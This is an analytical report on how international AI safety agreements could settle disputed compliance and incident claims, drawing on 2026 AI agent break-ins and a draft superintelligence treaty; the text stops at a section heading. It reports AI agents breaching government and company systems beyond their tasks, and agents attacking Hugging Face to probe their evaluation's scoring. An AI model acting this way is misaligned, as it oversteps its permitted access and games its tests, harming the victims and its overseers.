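# How international AI safety agreements handle disputed compliance and incident claims

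## What can be disputed, and what a dispute procedure has to settle

In international AI safety agreements, states accept limits or duties concerning advanced artificial intelligence. A state might promise to limit the computing power its laboratories use to train a model, or to make them test a model for dangerous capabilities before they release it. Some agreements are legally binding treaties, others are non-binding political promises, and the most ambitious exist only as drafts. Just Security's article *Governing AI Agents Globally* mentions a call by over 300 experts and 90 organisations for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026.

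The states that join an agreement, called its parties, will eventually disagree about whether one of them has kept it. A dispute procedure is the set of rules that determine which forum a claim goes to, such as a court, a council or a meeting of diplomats, and what happens to it there.

The prospect of such disputes also affects whether states sign. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. They propose verification, meaning checks that all parties follow the rules. But a check produces evidence, such as a sensor reading or an interview transcript, and someone still has to decide whether that evidence shows a breach.

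### Four kinds of dispute

The simplest disputes concern what a rule means. Suppose a treaty caps the number of operations in any one training run, and a laboratory trains two models below the cap and then merges them. The parties may agree on every fact and still disagree on whether that counts as one run. AI agreements will probably cause many such disputes, because their rules have to be technical but their purposes are not. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might establish that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, but showing that the limit addresses the danger would require a separate analysis. A party can therefore comply with the wording of a rule while other parties complain, with some justification, that it has defeated the rule's purpose.

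Sometimes a rule's meaning is clear, but it is unclear whether a state has followed it. For example, one state might conclude from satellite images that another is training a large model in an undeclared data centre. This is only a compliance concern until some forum has made a finding. Baker and colleagues divide the checking into two tasks. For declared computing, inspectors have to confirm that models and their outputs were produced as the party claims, and that the models have the properties the rules require. For undeclared computing, they have to rule out hidden data centres, large scattered collections of chips, and unreported use of known data centres.

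Disputes about undeclared computing will be harder to resolve, since a state that has none cannot easily prove it. Much of the accuser's evidence may come from national technical means (a state's own satellites, signals intelligence and similar ways of watching others), and outsiders have trouble checking intelligence whose source they cannot see. Baker and colleagues note a partial solution, which has a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation. A refusal to cooperate can be treated as grounds for presuming a violation, or as a violation in its own right. This helps because everyone can see whether inspectors were admitted, even if nobody can prove that a secret data centre does not exist.

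An incident claim starts from harm or danger, and there may be no obvious rule in play. An AI agent disables a hospital's booking system, the hospital's government blames a company abroad, and the company's home state replies that criminals were running a stolen copy. The governments may disagree on whether the event happened, whose system caused it and how serious it was. Attribution, the finding on who was responsible, itself comes apart into several findings. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three levels for cyber operations that an AI system initiates:

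- Technical attribution identifies the state whose system acted, from evidence such as code fingerprints, the origin of the infrastructure and the timing of the operation.
- Operational attribution identifies who configured and activated the system, from a record that authorised the deployment.
- Command attribution identifies who commanded the deployment.

A finding at one level does not establish the next. In the hospital case, forensic traces could identify the model with near certainty without showing who launched it. Attribution also does not settle whether anyone broke the law, which depends on whether the act violated an existing obligation.

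Disputes over self-disclosure concern a state's or a company's report on its own conduct. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* recounts that the Australian government criticised the American company OpenAI for taking almost three months to notify it that an AI agent had broken into a government website in June 2026. Unless a rule sets a deadline and specifies whether it runs from the event or from when the company notices it, a government can complain that a report was late but cannot show that the company broke a rule. Completeness is even harder to judge, because usually only the people who wrote a report know what it omits.

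One event can lead to all four disputes, and they require different expertise and evidence. Lawyers can argue about the meaning of a training cap from the text alone, whereas the hospital case needs forensic specialists and server logs.

### Six questions for any procedure

Whatever the dispute, the drafters of a procedure have to answer six questions.

1. Who may raise a claim? If only parties may, the procedure shuts out companies, whistleblowers and any state that stayed outside the agreement, even one that suffered the harm.
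2. What claims are in scope? A forum with power over compliance concerns may have to turn away an incident claim if nobody can name the rule that the incident broke. Wording can be generous here: a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let parties raise "ambiguous situations" as well as possible non-compliance.
3. Which body hears the claim? Judges, a council of governments and a technical secretariat will weigh the same evidence differently.
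4. By what deadlines? A clock may run on a clarification request, which is a formal question that the asked party must answer within a set time, or on a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request.
5. By what decision rule does the forum act, and what is the default outcome if it cannot reach a decision?
6. With what consequences? They may range from a published finding to the loss of benefits under the agreement or sanctions.

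The default outcome can matter more than the size of the required majority. If a council of 40 states needs three quarters of its members, or 30 votes, to order an inspection, eleven members can stop it by voting no or staying away. If the inspection instead goes ahead unless 30 members vote against it, the same eleven can guarantee that it happens by not voting against it. Under consensus, where a single objection blocks a decision, an accused party that takes part in the decision can secure the default outcome by objecting.

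### What general international law supplies

Some agreements leave several of these questions open. Their parties then fall back on general international law, which was not written for AI and offers fairly little guidance on them.

Under Article 33 of the United Nations Charter, the parties to a dispute whose continuance is likely to endanger international peace and security must first of all seek a peaceful solution. The article lists negotiation, enquiry (an investigation of the facts), mediation, conciliation, arbitration, judicial settlement and resort to regional bodies, and adds other peaceful means "of their own choice". The parties must try something, but Article 33 does not let either side hold the other to a particular method, and it sets no deadline. If the attempt fails, Article 37 requires them to refer the dispute to the Security Council. Under Article 35, any UN member may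 also bring a dispute to the Council or the General Assembly, whether or not it is involved. The Council may investigate and may recommend a procedure or terms of settlement, but this chapter of the Charter gives it no power to impose them. A dispute over how to count training operations would seldom endanger peace enough to meet Article 33's threshold.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, can give a binding judgment, but only between states that consent. Its Statute describes legal disputes broadly enough to cover most disputes over AI. The description includes disputes over how to interpret a treaty and over whether any fact exists that would breach an international obligation. A dispute over whether an incident occurred or a report was late would therefore qualify if a treaty made that a breach.

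The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented to its jurisdiction. *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes three ways to consent. Two states can agree to submit a particular dispute after it has arisen, as the United States and Canada did in 1981 over a maritime boundary. They can include a clause in a treaty that sends future disputes under it to the Court. Or a state can make a standing declaration that accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction towards any other state that has done the same. The United States made such a declaration in 1946 and withdrew it in 1985. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, in a version that postdates August 2023, lists 74 accepting states, including Britain,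 Germany, India and Japan but not China or Russia. A dispute between the United States and China could therefore reach the Court only through a treaty clause or an agreement to submit that particular dispute, and a government has little reason to sign such an agreement once it has been publicly accused.

Standing declarations also have exceptions. Australia, Austria, Belgium and Canada all exclude disputes that the parties have agreed to settle by another method, so an AI treaty with a weak dispute procedure might keep a case out of the Court without providing much of an alternative. In August 2023, Canada rewrote its declaration to exclude any claim made without at least six months' written notice. It also kept the right to amend or withdraw the declaration with immediate effect, so a state that gives the required notice also gives Canada at least six months to block the claim. *Compulsory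 in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) calls the 2023 change an "effective withdrawal".

Once a case is properly before the Court, the accused state has fewer ways to stall. The judges decide by majority, and if one side fails to appear, they may still rule for the other if they find that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law. They can commission an enquiry or an expert opinion, and indicate provisional measures to protect either side's rights in the meantime. Proceedings can still be slow. The Statute leaves the timetable to the Court, and the advisory opinion on climate change that the General Assembly requested in 2023 arrived in July 2025. Judgments, unlike advisory opinions, are binding, but if the losing state does not comply, the winner has to ask the Security Council for enforcement, which any of the five permanent members, including the United States and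 China, can veto.

A state that loses patience may prefer to stop performing the treaty. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 convention on how treaties work, permits this after a material breach, which means either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a guide to the text, describes it as a codification of established customary law, which binds states more widely than the Convention's own membership. In a treaty between two states, the injured party may invoke the breach to suspend or terminate the treaty. Where there are many parties, the rights differ:

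- All the other parties, if unanimous, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either towards the defaulting state alone or among everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state.
- Any party other than the defaulting state may suspend the treaty for itself, if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes the position of every party.

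The last of these fits a mutual cap on AI development well, since one secret training run changes the position of every state that kept to the cap. But all of them presuppose a breach, which the accused state will deny. Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend the treaty must notify the other parties and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, they must all seek a solution by the means in Article 33 of the UN Charter, the same means they started with. If they find none within twelve months, either side may start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General. No body in this process can make a binding finding that an ordinary treaty breach took place. Waiting is also risky, because under Article 45 a state that knows of a breach but acts as though it accepts the treaty's continued operation can lose the right to invoke that breach.

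Suspending a safety agreement is an odd remedy for a breach because it frees the injured party to do what the treaty forbade. If one party carries out a dangerous training run, the other may respond with its own.

### States sign, developers hold the evidence

The missiles and warheads disputed in classic arms control normally belong to governments, but an AI model more often belongs to a developer, the company or laboratory that builds or runs it. The developer has the training logs, the internal test results and the records of which customer ran which agent, but it usually hasn't signed the agreement. Just Security notes that international law does not bind companies directly, and that an AI agent's acts are not directly attributable to a state. States are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, but an agent's conduct may be hard to foresee.

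The three levels of attribution are similarly hard to apply to commercial agents. At the technical level, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* requires proof that the system was under a state's effective control. At the operational level, it calls for a record that names a unit or commander. A commercial agent that strays beyond its task may have no commander, and the closest thing to a deployment record may be a customer's account history. The agent's home state could accept all the forensic findings and still deny that the incident is attributable to it.

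Lawyers try to bridge the gap with duties on the state to control what happens in its territory. Just Security says that states "arguably" have a duty of due diligence, under which they must seek to prevent or mitigate the harm that agents cause abroad. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar duty from the right to life, arguing that states have a positive obligation to take precautions against AI threats whether public or private enterprises control the design. Under either duty, the accuser has to show that the government took too little care, rather than that it ran the system. This is easier to argue but still requires evidence from inside the company.

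That evidence has to come through the government. Under Article 44 of its Statute, even the International Court of Justice must apply to the state concerned when it wants to gather evidence on that state's territory. The state can pass on only what its domestic law allows it to obtain from the developer. If it provides nothing, the forum may be unable to determine whether the government was unable or unwilling to get the records.

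Luo (2026) asks how states could carry out their own duties by regulating the companies that supply computing power, rather than relying on the developer. Cloud and compute providers can identify customers, preserve records, monitor certain uses and restrict access in defined cases. Luo does not claim that international law imposes a general due-diligence duty on these providers. Such regulation would be most useful in a dispute if it took effect before the disputed events, because providers might otherwise not have kept the relevant logs. Checks that rely less on a company's goodwill will take longer to develop. Baker and colleagues propose security features inside AI chips and monitoring devices attached to them, but expect that both could be circumvented until research advances substantially. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but their results would be less certain.

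A state with no large developer of its own is in the weakest position. GovInsider's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach means for governments*, written from a small state's point of view after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform in July 2026, says that even where responsibility exists, "there may be nobody we can readily compel". It recommends relying on the powers such a government does hold, which are to set the terms on which it buys AI systems, decide whether to deploy them, and switch them off within seconds.

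## The 2026 AI agent incidents, handled without an agreed forum

In 2026, AI agents from several American developers got into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, for instance by searching websites and running commands. The National's *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among the companies involved. No treaty gave the victims a forum for their claims or required the developers to report incidents, so both sides improvised. The best documented case concerns an Australian government website.

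### Who told whom about the Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance system, Medicare, has a website where anyone can download aggregate Medicare statistics. In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent went beyond the published figures and opened non-public files.

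Services Australia did not notice. On 23 November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, at a senator's request, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened next:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally, after a search through billions of earlier training and evaluation runs.
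- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's security staff came across it in a daily sweep of the inbox.
- On 15 September, they confirmed that the weakness OpenAI had described was real.
- The news took nine days from the email to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

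Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, at a press conference in New York during the UN General Assembly. He had already met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company took "way too long" to inform the government and did so in an unacceptable way. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Altman in early September, about a week before OpenAI sent its email. The company already knew about the breach by then, though Altman may not have.

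The email came about twelve weeks after the breach, and OpenAI did not know about the breach for nearly eight of those weeks. A reporting deadline that ran from discovery would therefore have shortened only the last four weeks. If the deadline had run from the event, OpenAI could have violated it before knowing there was anything to report. Neither deadline would have shortened the nine days during which the news then remained within the Australian government.

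OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the delay to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his testimony that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wrote to their technical counterparts rather than to ministers. He conceded that both choices were wrong.

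Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Most dispute procedures start when an injured party complains, but Australia couldn't complain until the developer told it about the breach. Some claims therefore can't begin without a duty to report incidents.

### What Australia and OpenAI disagreed about

Both sides said from the start that they had no evidence the agent had accessed patient records, but they differed on what else it had done. On 24 September Albanese said that it had written files to an internal server. OpenAI's public statement that day mentioned only aggregate health statistics and internal file names, so Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) treated the written files as an uncorroborated allegation. But OpenAI had told Services Australia two weeks earlier, in the email, that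 its model had created a small test file on the server and read it back. Anyone with both documents could have quickly seen that at least part of the apparent conflict came from the difference between OpenAI's private and public accounts.

The dispute over credentials, meaning passwords and access keys, went differently because OpenAI changed its account. In the email, it reported no evidence that the model had accessed any. On 28 September it published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), along with a fuller account of the breach. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) lists credentials among what OpenAI now said the model had accessed at Services Australia. The first report may well have been honest, but it was wrong about something that matters for server security.

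This shows why rules for self-disclosure are hard to write. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learned to report early, even with partial information. But early reports will contain more mistakes, and if an agreement treats a mistaken report as a false one, developers will have a reason to wait until they are certain. A procedure meant to encourage early reports has to let developers correct them.

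OpenAI admitted more about the other agencies than Australia had alleged. Albanese had named three more bodies whose websites the agents might have visited: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian Department of Health, and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Marles said these visits appeared to be "entirely normal" and had involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Four days later, OpenAI said its agents had received configuration data and operational logs from the crime statistics bureau, and configuration data and aggregate survey results from the Victorian health system. It said they had also tried to bypass access controls at the Institute, but failed.

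OpenAI said it was unclear to what extent the Victorian information should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's own access policies. The parties could therefore agree on every file the agent had opened and still disagree on whether it had permission to open them. To decide, a forum would need the website owner's access policy as well as the developer's logs.

Australia and OpenAI were closer on how serious the breach was. Albanese called it unprecedented, but Marles described its impact as relatively minor, and in November Albanese said much the same about its direct implications. Kwon called it "not super-sophisticated" and accidental. By the hearing, the main remaining complaint was about lateness, which OpenAI had conceded. The dispute shrank because OpenAI apologised, and no forum had to make a finding against it. If OpenAI had denied the breach or insisted that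 four weeks was a reasonable time to investigate, Australia would have had no agreed standard to hold it to.

### Who checked the claims, and what followed

Services Australia's security staff confirmed the weakness themselves, with help from penetration testers, who probe systems for flaws. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, assisted a forensic investigation. The Prime Minister's department ran a "rapid review" of how the government had handled the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists Services Australia, which had overlooked the email for a day and a half, among the review's participants.

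On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it kept the report itself secret, citing national security, according to Albanese. OpenAI, meanwhile, told Australians that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of its own data for similar incidents. Each side investigated the evidence it held, and outsiders can compare only what has since become public.

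Albanese said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences", but there have been none so far. The Australian Federal Police said in early November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government had publicly accused the company but had apparently not lodged a complaint with the police. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, which would explain the lack of a complaint, but when a reporter asked Albanese whether that was why OpenAI had avoided charges, he did not answer directly.

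Australia now plans to change the law, but accounts differ on how firm the plan is. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to say immediately when their models go rogue. Under recommendation 3, however, the government should only "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations contain no reporting rule and no start date. The government says it will introduce legislation in 2027, with a new regulator that can penalise companies for failing to notify it rapidly. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. Until then, disclosure remains entirely at the companies' discretion, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí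 po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

Officials will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the breach, but they would still need to know what steps the company took, and most of that evidence may be on servers in the United States. Perhaps for this reason, the Australian government is encouraging AI companies to train models in Australia, which it thinks would give it more "access and influence".

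### Hugging Face and the outside reviewers

OpenAI found the June breach of the Medicare portal only because of a later one. Between 11 and 13 July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, its agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out, then began searching its older records for other victims. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

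Events happened in the reverse order from the Medicare case. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and said so before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. Hugging Face could establish that the attack took place, and OpenAI identified who was responsible. OpenAI admitted its part within four days, so nobody had to prove it against the company's denial.

The first accounts understated the scale of the attack. Science Media Centre's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself*, a collection of expert comments, introduced it as the work of one autonomous agent. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside organisations, METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published their own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the reports found that about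 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. A forum that had ruled in July on the early accounts would have greatly underestimated the number of agents involved.

METR also judged that the agents had acted mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The motive does not affect whether Hugging Face suffered a break-in, but it does affect what a safety agreement should require next. If agents attack outsiders to understand their own tests, the developer has to change how it designs and supervises those tests, and better security at the victim's end would solve only part of the problem.

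METR and Redwood are private organisations and could not compel OpenAI to give them anything. OpenAI held the agents' messages and reasoning, so the reviewers depended on its cooperation to see them. The reviewers agreed with OpenAI on the number of agents, which is reassuring because they had independent reputations to protect. Three separate investigations would be stronger confirmation, because a gap in OpenAI's records could mislead all three organisations in the same way. Hugging Face's server logs would be a useful cross-check, and an agreed procedure could require both companies to preserve and hand over their records.

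Both companies are American, so no government had to accuse another. A foreign victim might have been less willing to accept reviewers who worked with the developer's permission, however competent they were.

### Google, Meta and Anthropic

The remaining cases are less well documented. Google reportedly confirmed an event from May only after a press report in September. When a company confirms an event that late, outsiders cannot tell whether it was still investigating or had decided to keep quiet. They would need internal records to find out, such as the date Google's staff first identified the event.

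Meta reportedly blamed a contractor that carried out testing, which makes this a dispute over operational attribution. The contractor may have launched the test while Meta supplied the model and the instructions, and a rule that places duties on "the developer" would leave unclear which of them had to report. If they were based in different countries, each government could say the other's company was responsible.

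Anthropic itself disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. The committee had little besides Orr's word to go on, although the review was large and Anthropic had already shown that it would report bad news. The absence of reports from Australian agencies was not much evidence either way, because Services Australia had missed a breach that OpenAI's review found.

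### Which of the six questions went unanswered

None of the five cases had an agreed deadline, decision rule or set of consequences. The gaps varied from case to case on who may raise a claim, which claims are in scope and which body hears them.

In the Medicare case, Australia could raise its claim at a press conference and question OpenAI in parliament. But no rule defined which incidents OpenAI had to report, and no body weighed both sides' evidence. Hugging Face also had to raise its claim in public, though METR and Redwood did some of the work of a fact-finding body. They could publish their findings but could not order OpenAI or Hugging Face to act on them.

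In the Google case, it was unclear who could force disclosure, and a news outlet ended up doing so. In the Meta case, it was unclear which body could decide between a developer and its contractor. For Anthropic's disclosures, there was no rule on what a complete report must cover and no body that could test whether the company's reports were complete.

Without a decision rule, there was also no agreed default outcome. In practice, a developer's account stood until the developer revised it or someone else published a better one. OpenAI's statement that it had found no access to credentials stood for 18 days while Services Australia was deciding how to secure its server.

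## The draft agreement against superintelligence, with an executive council as judge

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a draft treaty that would halt the race towards superintelligence and provide a forum for disputes between states over AI. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta wrote it in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which calls for such a halt. They say that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty. They also call many of its numbers guesses and leave much of the detail to unwritten annexes. But the articles on disputes are specific enough to test on an invented case.

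### What the draft bans, and who runs it

The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the limits apply to the computing that goes into training. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic:

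- Parties must prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations.
- For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the party must give the code and an estimate of the computing to an international body in advance, and let its staff examine the training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Runs below 10²² operations need no approval.

A stricter ceiling of 10²³ applies to further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computing as the draft would allow.

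Within 120 days, the draft also requires parties to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities, where monitors can check what the chips are doing. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. It also bans some research, including work that would make general-purpose models much cheaper to train.

Scher and colleagues favour numerical caps partly because such limits prevent arguments over vague wording. They also specify how to count operations when a laboratory uses less precise arithmetic. But the definition of a training run does not mention merging, so the dispute over two merged models could still arise. A research division answers questions about which research is restricted, and researchers and companies can submit them as well as governments.

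That division belongs to the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, coordinates monitoring and collects information from the parties. Its Director-General answers to the Executive Council, which approves inspections, sets policy and judges disputes. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal digest of the draft from May 2026, says these may "perhaps ultimately" be the only two. The Council can invite other parties to join its debates, but they cannot vote.

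### From a complaint to a ruling

Article XI sets out the dispute procedure in four steps:

1. A party that has a concern notifies the party it suspects, and shares the concern with the Director-General and the Council.
2. The suspected party acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides clarification within five days.
3. If that does not resolve the matter, the complaining party can ask the Council to help settle it. The Council shares relevant information that it holds, and may have the Technical Body gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
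4. If the Council determines that there was a violation, it can act against the party responsible.

The draft lists four possible consequences. The Council may require extra monitoring or restrictions, require the party to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which can include military force. The first two are orders to the party at fault, while the last two depend on other states. The draft also envisages chips that the Council could switch off remotely, which would help enforce an order at a declared facility but probably not at a hidden one.

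Only parties may start this procedure, and even "ambiguous situations" must relate to how a party is implementing the agreement. A break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would not qualify just because it did harm, since the draft has no general duty to prevent or report such incidents. A party that discovers a training run above the limits must report and halt it, but the draft sets no deadline for the report.

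The two deadlines in Article XI are also less strict than they look. The five days presumably run from the notice, but the suspected party could argue that they run from its acknowledgement, which might give it another day and a half. It also faces no penalty for missing either deadline. The complaining party can then go to the Council, but it could have done the same after an unconvincing answer. The suspected party would have more reason to reply if the draft penalised a refusal to cooperate, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

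In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say that the Council could take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. They also mention the International Court of Justice, but Article XI lacks the clause that would give the Court jurisdiction.

### Inspections and whistleblowers

Satellite images can show a building's cooling equipment but not what the chips inside are computing, so Article X allows challenge inspections when there is credible information about dangerous AI activities. A party can request an inspection, or the Council can propose one based on the Technical Body's analysis. In both cases, the Council must approve the inspection by consensus.

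The host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, other parties may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles as they leave. These measures would make it hard to remove racks of chips but would do little to stop an operator from deleting the training logs, perhaps from another building. Article X does not mention preserving data.

The inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors. The Technical Body keeps lists of approved people so that the two parties don't have to start the selection from scratch each time. But the article does not say what happens if the inspected party rejects every available inspector, and a day is little time to resolve such a dispute. Inspectors may give the Council only information relevant to the agreement, which partly protects the inspected party's commercial and military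 secrets.

No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council agrees by consensus to change the number. The cap makes it harder to use inspections for harassment or industrial espionage. It could be a problem in a large country with many small suspicious sites, because a visit that finds nothing still counts toward the 20.

The draft does not require a party to finish the exchange under Article XI before it requests an inspection. Asking a question first takes little effort and may clear up an innocent mistake, but it also gives a guilty party up to five days' warning.

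Much of the evidence will come from people who work for the suspected party or its companies. The draft protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report violations in good faith, along with relatives and associates whom the report puts at risk. They can report anonymously to the Technical Body, and a non-disclosure agreement cannot lawfully stop them. Parties must offer them asylum or other humanitarian protection and help them travel safely. If a government punishes a whistleblower, or someone reveals a protected identity without authority, that is also a violation, and the Council can impose the consequences in Article XI.

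These rules can give the Technical Body evidence that only developers hold. An engineer who knows about a secret training run can report it to the Technical Body without going through her government or employer. She cannot start a formal dispute, but the Council can propose an inspection based on her report. Scher and colleagues considered paying whistleblowers but left this out of the text, noting that a state might see it as paying its citizens to defect.

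### An undeclared data centre, day by day

Suppose that Party A suspects Party B of running 1,000 H100 chips in an undeclared warehouse. Suppose also that neither party sits on the Council, and that B starts a prohibited training run on the day A complains. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. On the same assumptions, 1,000 would need less than 12 days.

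- **1 March, 9 a.m.** A notifies B and informs the Director-General and the Council.
- **2 March, 9 p.m.** B's 36 hours to acknowledge the notice run out.
- **6 March, 9 a.m.** B's five days to explain run out. B replies that the warehouse holds ordinary web servers. A doesn't believe it, refers the dispute to the Council and requests an inspection.
- **8 March, 9 a.m.** The United States and China both approve the inspection. The draft gives them no deadline, so the two days here are a guess.
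- **9 March, 9 a.m.** B's 24 hours to open the warehouse run out, and the inspectors go in.
- **13 March.** Without the inspection, the training run would have passed the limit early that morning.

The inspectors arrive about four days before the run would pass the limit. But A was lucky to complain on the day the run began. If B had started a week earlier, the run would have passed the limit on 6 March, a few hours before B's deadline to explain the building. If A had skipped the questions and requested an inspection on 1 March, and the Council had agreed that day, the inspectors could have entered on 2 March.

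Inspectors would probably find it easy to establish that B had more than 16 undeclared H100s, which is itself a violation, but they would need logs or other technical evidence to establish what B had trained on them. After the inspection, the Council would still have to decide whether there was a violation and what to do about it, again without a deadline.

### Why the deadlines are short

Scher and colleagues modelled much of this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a party up to ten days to answer a request for clarification. They cut this to five days because developments in computing spread quickly, and say even that may be too long. They worry more that a frightened state will take protective actions before the Council rules, and hope the procedure is fast enough that parties will wait.

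Article XII covers these actions. If there is credible evidence that any state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to, a party may do what is necessary and proportionate to stop it. That can include sabotaging AI development through cyber operations, seizing chips, or destroying hardware by military force. The article applies to states outside the agreement as well as to parties.

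Force is supposed to be a last resort. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", a party should first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A party that uses force must limit harm to civilians where practical and, as soon as security permits, publish a statement of its targets, its purpose and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime.

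In return, other parties agree not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation, and not to retaliate. Other treaties often leave such threats unspoken, but Scher and colleagues state these terms explicitly because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what would trigger a response. They cite the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 as evidence that states already act this way.

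A party can act on credible evidence without waiting for a ruling from the Council, and in practice it judges for itself whether its evidence is credible. The definitions make this easier in some cases, because anyone who carries out unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. The presumption does not cover breaches of the chip rules, so in the warehouse example A would need credible evidence of what B was using the undeclared chips for, not just proof that B had them. Evidence of a training run above 10²⁴ operations would be enough, even if B's engineers were only trying to improve a translation service.

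The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and lawyers have long disagreed about how far a state may act before an attack happens. Parties could perhaps accept a broader view of self-defence among themselves by signing, but a state outside the agreement would not have accepted it and would probably call the bombing of its data centres aggression.

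The Council reviews every protective action afterwards. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose the same consequences as for any other violation. The target, if it is a party, can also bring a complaint under Article XI, which expressly covers misuse of protective actions. The attacker would then have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Neither article allows the Council to order a halt while it considers the matter, and the promise not to retaliate covers only actions that meet the draft's conditions. Until the Council rules, the two sides can therefore dispute whether the action met those conditions, and so whether the target may retaliate.

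The Council's lack of a deadline therefore matters more than the length of the other two deadlines. A state that fears that a prohibited run will finish on 13 March might wait until the 10th for a ruling it knows is coming, but it has much less reason to wait for one that may never arrive.

### When the accused sits on the Council

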